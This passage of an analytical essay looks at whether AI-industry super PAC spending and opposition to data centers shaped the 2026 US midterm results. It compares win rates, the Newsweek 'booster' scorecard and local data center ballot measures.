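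The primaries raise the same problem. By the end of June, Leading the Future had supported 26 candidates whose primaries were over, and 25 had won. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* discounts some of the earliest wins, in Texas. Chris Gober and Jessica Steinmann each won more than half the vote there, enough to avoid a runoff, which Transformer takes as proof that their races "were never close". Leading the Future's network had spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on Steinmann.

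The conclusion goes a little too far. A candidate may win easily partly because an outside group bought a lot of advertising, as Leading the Future's affiliate did for Gober. The final margins show that neither candidate needed every dollar, but not what would have happened without the ads. They also make these races poor evidence that the network can win a hard one.

### How the two networks described their results

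Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. It said it had spent $63 million and won 10 of 17 congressional races, Bloomberg reported. That 59 percent win rate was much lower than Fairshake's, and the network had planned to compete in about three times as many races.

Most of the $63 million does not appear in the two affiliates' reports of spending on candidates. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* puts the Republican affiliate's independent expenditures at $7.9 million as of December 1. The same tracker gives $18.5 million for Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Democratic affiliate. These total $26.4 million, leaving almost $37 million. Some of the rest probably paid for the nonprofit's issue ads, and at least $3 million went to another super PAC, which supported Scott Wiener in San Francisco. Issue ads have no winner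 or loser, so the $63 million should not be read as the cost of 10 victories.

The affiliates' win rate was also lower by dollars spent than by candidates backed. They spent about $16.8 million, or 64 percent of their total, on Bores, Marques and Singer, three of their seven losing candidates. Nearly all of that was for Bores. Transformer reports that Jobs and Democracy PAC alone spent $15 million for Bores, which suggests that the $15 million Stan attributed to Public First did not include other groups. Citation Needed gives lower figures for both Bores ($13.2 million) and the affiliates' total, so the share is the same.

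| Measure | Fairshake | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races won | 86 of 93, by its own count | At most 46 of 50 | 10 of 17, by its own count |
| Competitive general election races won | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Share of money on the losing side | About half | At least 21% | At least 64% of the affiliates' spending |

The networks' records are much closer in the second row than in the first, although the second row combines different definitions of a competitive race. Leading the Future has the best record by money mainly because it got the result it wanted in the most expensive primary.

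The two AI networks' preferred candidates faced each other in Florida's 25th District. Public First spent about $1.6 million on the race, with $857,426 supporting Singer and $740,265 opposing Daniel Franzese, another Republican. The Intercept found that the network spent nothing on general elections until late October, and Citation Needed's October tally already included both sums, so the money was spent on the primary. Singer won the nomination but lost to Moskowitz, whom Leading the Future had supported.

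The change of control in Congress is stronger evidence for Public First's claim of a "crushing blow". Republicans had led the attempts to override state AI laws, and from January they will no longer decide which bills reach the floor, so it will be harder to pass a national rule without safeguards. But Public First had helped Republicans as well as Democrats, and Democrats won control of both chambers mostly through races where it spent nothing.

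Leading the Future could still spend its remaining $20 million in the next election, which may worry some legislators. White argues that much of Fairshake's influence came from fear of its dominance, and that the defeats in November reduced that fear. The same reasoning applies to Leading the Future, although it beat Bores in its most expensive race.

### Republicans without AI money

In TIME's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) wrote that voters' opposition to data centers helped shape key races, while pro-AI super PACs struggled to turn money into victories. The claim about super PACs is right for close races. But showing that Republicans lost their seats because of AI would require evidence that Republicans connected with AI did worse than similar Republicans without that connection.

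The main Republican super PACs provide a rough comparison. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* uses FEC filings through November 13 to calculate what share of each group's general election money supported winners or opposed losers. The share was 3 percent of $345.1 million for SLF PAC, which works on Senate races, and 4 percent of $221.5 million for CLF, its House counterpart. For their Democratic equivalents, it was 100 percent for WinSenate and 91 percent for HMP.

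Republicans in close races therefore lost almost everywhere, whether or not an AI group had helped them. Five losses in six is what we would expect from any group that supported Republicans in such seats that year. The comparison is imperfect because the party groups' figures measure dollars, so a few very expensive Senate races count heavily, but only a large error would change the conclusion.

Fairshake's Republican affiliate spent 22 percent of its general election money on winners, several times the share for the main Republican groups. Most of that 22 percent probably went to one race, in Nebraska, so the higher share is not good evidence that crypto was popular.

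Groups with no stake in AI could also claim that voters had endorsed their cause. Everytown, which campaigns for gun control, put $34.7 million into 11 races that had been decided, all of it on the winning side. The League of Conservation Voters' super PAC had 97 percent of its $44.5 million on the winning side, and Government That Works PAC, which ran a "Data Center Darline" ad in South Carolina, had 99 percent of its $32.7 million there. These records alone don't show that guns or data centers decided the races.

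The results were similar in races where AI executives and companies gave to candidates but no AI super PAC spent money. Citation Needed lists 20 such candidates, 14 of whom had a decided general election. All eight Democrats won. Of the six Republicans, the three in seats that Cook rated solid or likely for their party won, including House Speaker Mike Johnson. Zach Nunn in Iowa, Mike Lawler in New York and Michael Whatley in North Carolina lost. The candidate's party and Cook's rating were enough to predict all of these results except Lawler's, because Cook rated his race a toss-up.

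South Carolina is the strongest case that the attack on data centers affected a result, because Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points in 2024 and Graham had become the symbol of the data center issue. Andrews won by 4.4 points. If the attack persuaded even 2.2 percent of voters to switch from Graham to Andrews, it decided the race. That many switches is quite possible, given how much of Andrews's campaign was about electricity bills.

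But Democrats won other conservative states too. James Talarico beat Ken Paxton in the Senate race in Texas, which Trump had carried by 14 points. White mentions only crypto spending there. Paxton's impeachment and years of legal trouble make Texas an imperfect comparison, but it shows that a Republican could lose such a state without AI money.

People in the industry can use these comparisons to argue that the election was not a verdict on AI. The argument is fairly strong for individual races but weaker for the election as a whole, because the backlash against data centers may have been part of the Democratic wave. If anger about data centers added to anger about prices and hurt Republicans everywhere, those with and without AI money would have suffered equally, and comparing them would not reveal the effect.

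A survey after the vote could help separate them by asking people why they chose their candidate before showing a list of reasons that includes AI. Researchers could also compare towns facing a proposed data center with similar towns nearby. If Republicans lost more ground in the towns facing a data center, that would be good evidence that the issue changed votes.

### Newsweek's scorecard

Newsweek made the most specific claim that candidates' records on AI hurt them. It rates members of Congress on their votes and public statements about AI and calls those who favor it "boosters". Newsweek reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were boosters, and concluded that lawmakers with the most favorable records on AI were the most likely to lose.

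The figure means little without the share of boosters among all House Republicans, which Newsweek did not give. If half of them were boosters and AI had no effect on who lost, the chance that 13 or more of the 15 losers would be boosters is about 1 in 270. If 80 percent were boosters, the chance would be about 40 percent, and the finding would be unremarkable.

Newsweek labels the average Republican in Congress a "Lean Booster" on data centers, which suggests that boosters were common in the party, at least on that issue. The best test of whether being a booster affected members' chances of reelection would compare boosters with skeptics in equally close districts. The share of boosters among all House Republicans would be a weaker guide, because members in safe seats rarely lose whatever their record. Most of the 13 boosters Newsweek names held seats that Democrats had been trying to win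 for years, such as Brian Fitzpatrick's in Pennsylvania and Jen Kiggans's in Virginia.

Democrats could provide another test. On issues other than data centers, the two parties' average scores were close, so some Democrats must have had fairly favorable records on AI. Rouhandeh gives the example of Ritchie Torres of New York, who scored 3.4 on Newsweek's scale of 1 to 5. If such records lost them votes, these Democrats should have done worse than other Democrats. But Newsweek compared only the incumbents who lost, and they were overwhelmingly Republicans.

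The count was also early. Newsweek published it on the morning of November 4, when the Michigan race of Bill Huizenga, a House Republican, was still too close to call. White later reported that Huizenga had lost. Because the percentage is based on 15 people, a few more names could change it noticeably.

The Senate figures contain plain mistakes. Newsweek says that "two of the five" defeated Republican incumbents were boosters, "or 60 percent", but two of five is 40 percent. The 60 percent may come from counting Graham as a third booster because of the AI money, which would confuse a senator's record with the donors' choices. Hinson, one of the two boosters it names, was a House member running for an open Senate seat, not an incumbent senator. White's results show that four sitting Republican senators lost: Graham, Husted, Collins and Marshall. Newsweek probably reached five by adding Hinson.

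### The data center ballot measures

On the same day, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. This is much more direct evidence of what voters thought, because a ballot measure has no party label or candidate. Someone who wanted to punish Trump or lower grocery prices had no obvious reason to vote against a data center. The Democratic wave could have affected the outcome only through turnout, and polls had found that most Republicans opposed data centers too.

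The votes also matched the polling, even though people sometimes give an interviewer an easy answer and act differently when the decision is real. The measures went against data centers nearly everywhere, as expected if opinion in most of the 41 places resembled the national opposition that Gallup had found.

The 98 percent rejection rate overstates how often data centers would lose if every community voted on one. Local questions usually reach the ballot where people are already fighting over a project, and often because opponents collected signatures.

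The measures also covered only data centers, which are one part of the AI debate. A voter could like AI and still vote against a data center because of its water use, and many heavy AI users in the Annenberg survey liked AI but opposed data centers. The measures did not address how strictly to regulate AI developers or whether federal law should override state law, the issues the two networks were fighting over.

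A ballot measure also lets people vote on data centers separately from other issues. A Republican in South Carolina who disliked data centers had to decide whether that was reason enough to elect a Democratic senator, while in a local referendum the same person could reject the data center and still vote for every Republican on the ballot. The 40 defeats show that opposition to local data centers was widespread, but they do not show how many people would change their vote for Congress over it.
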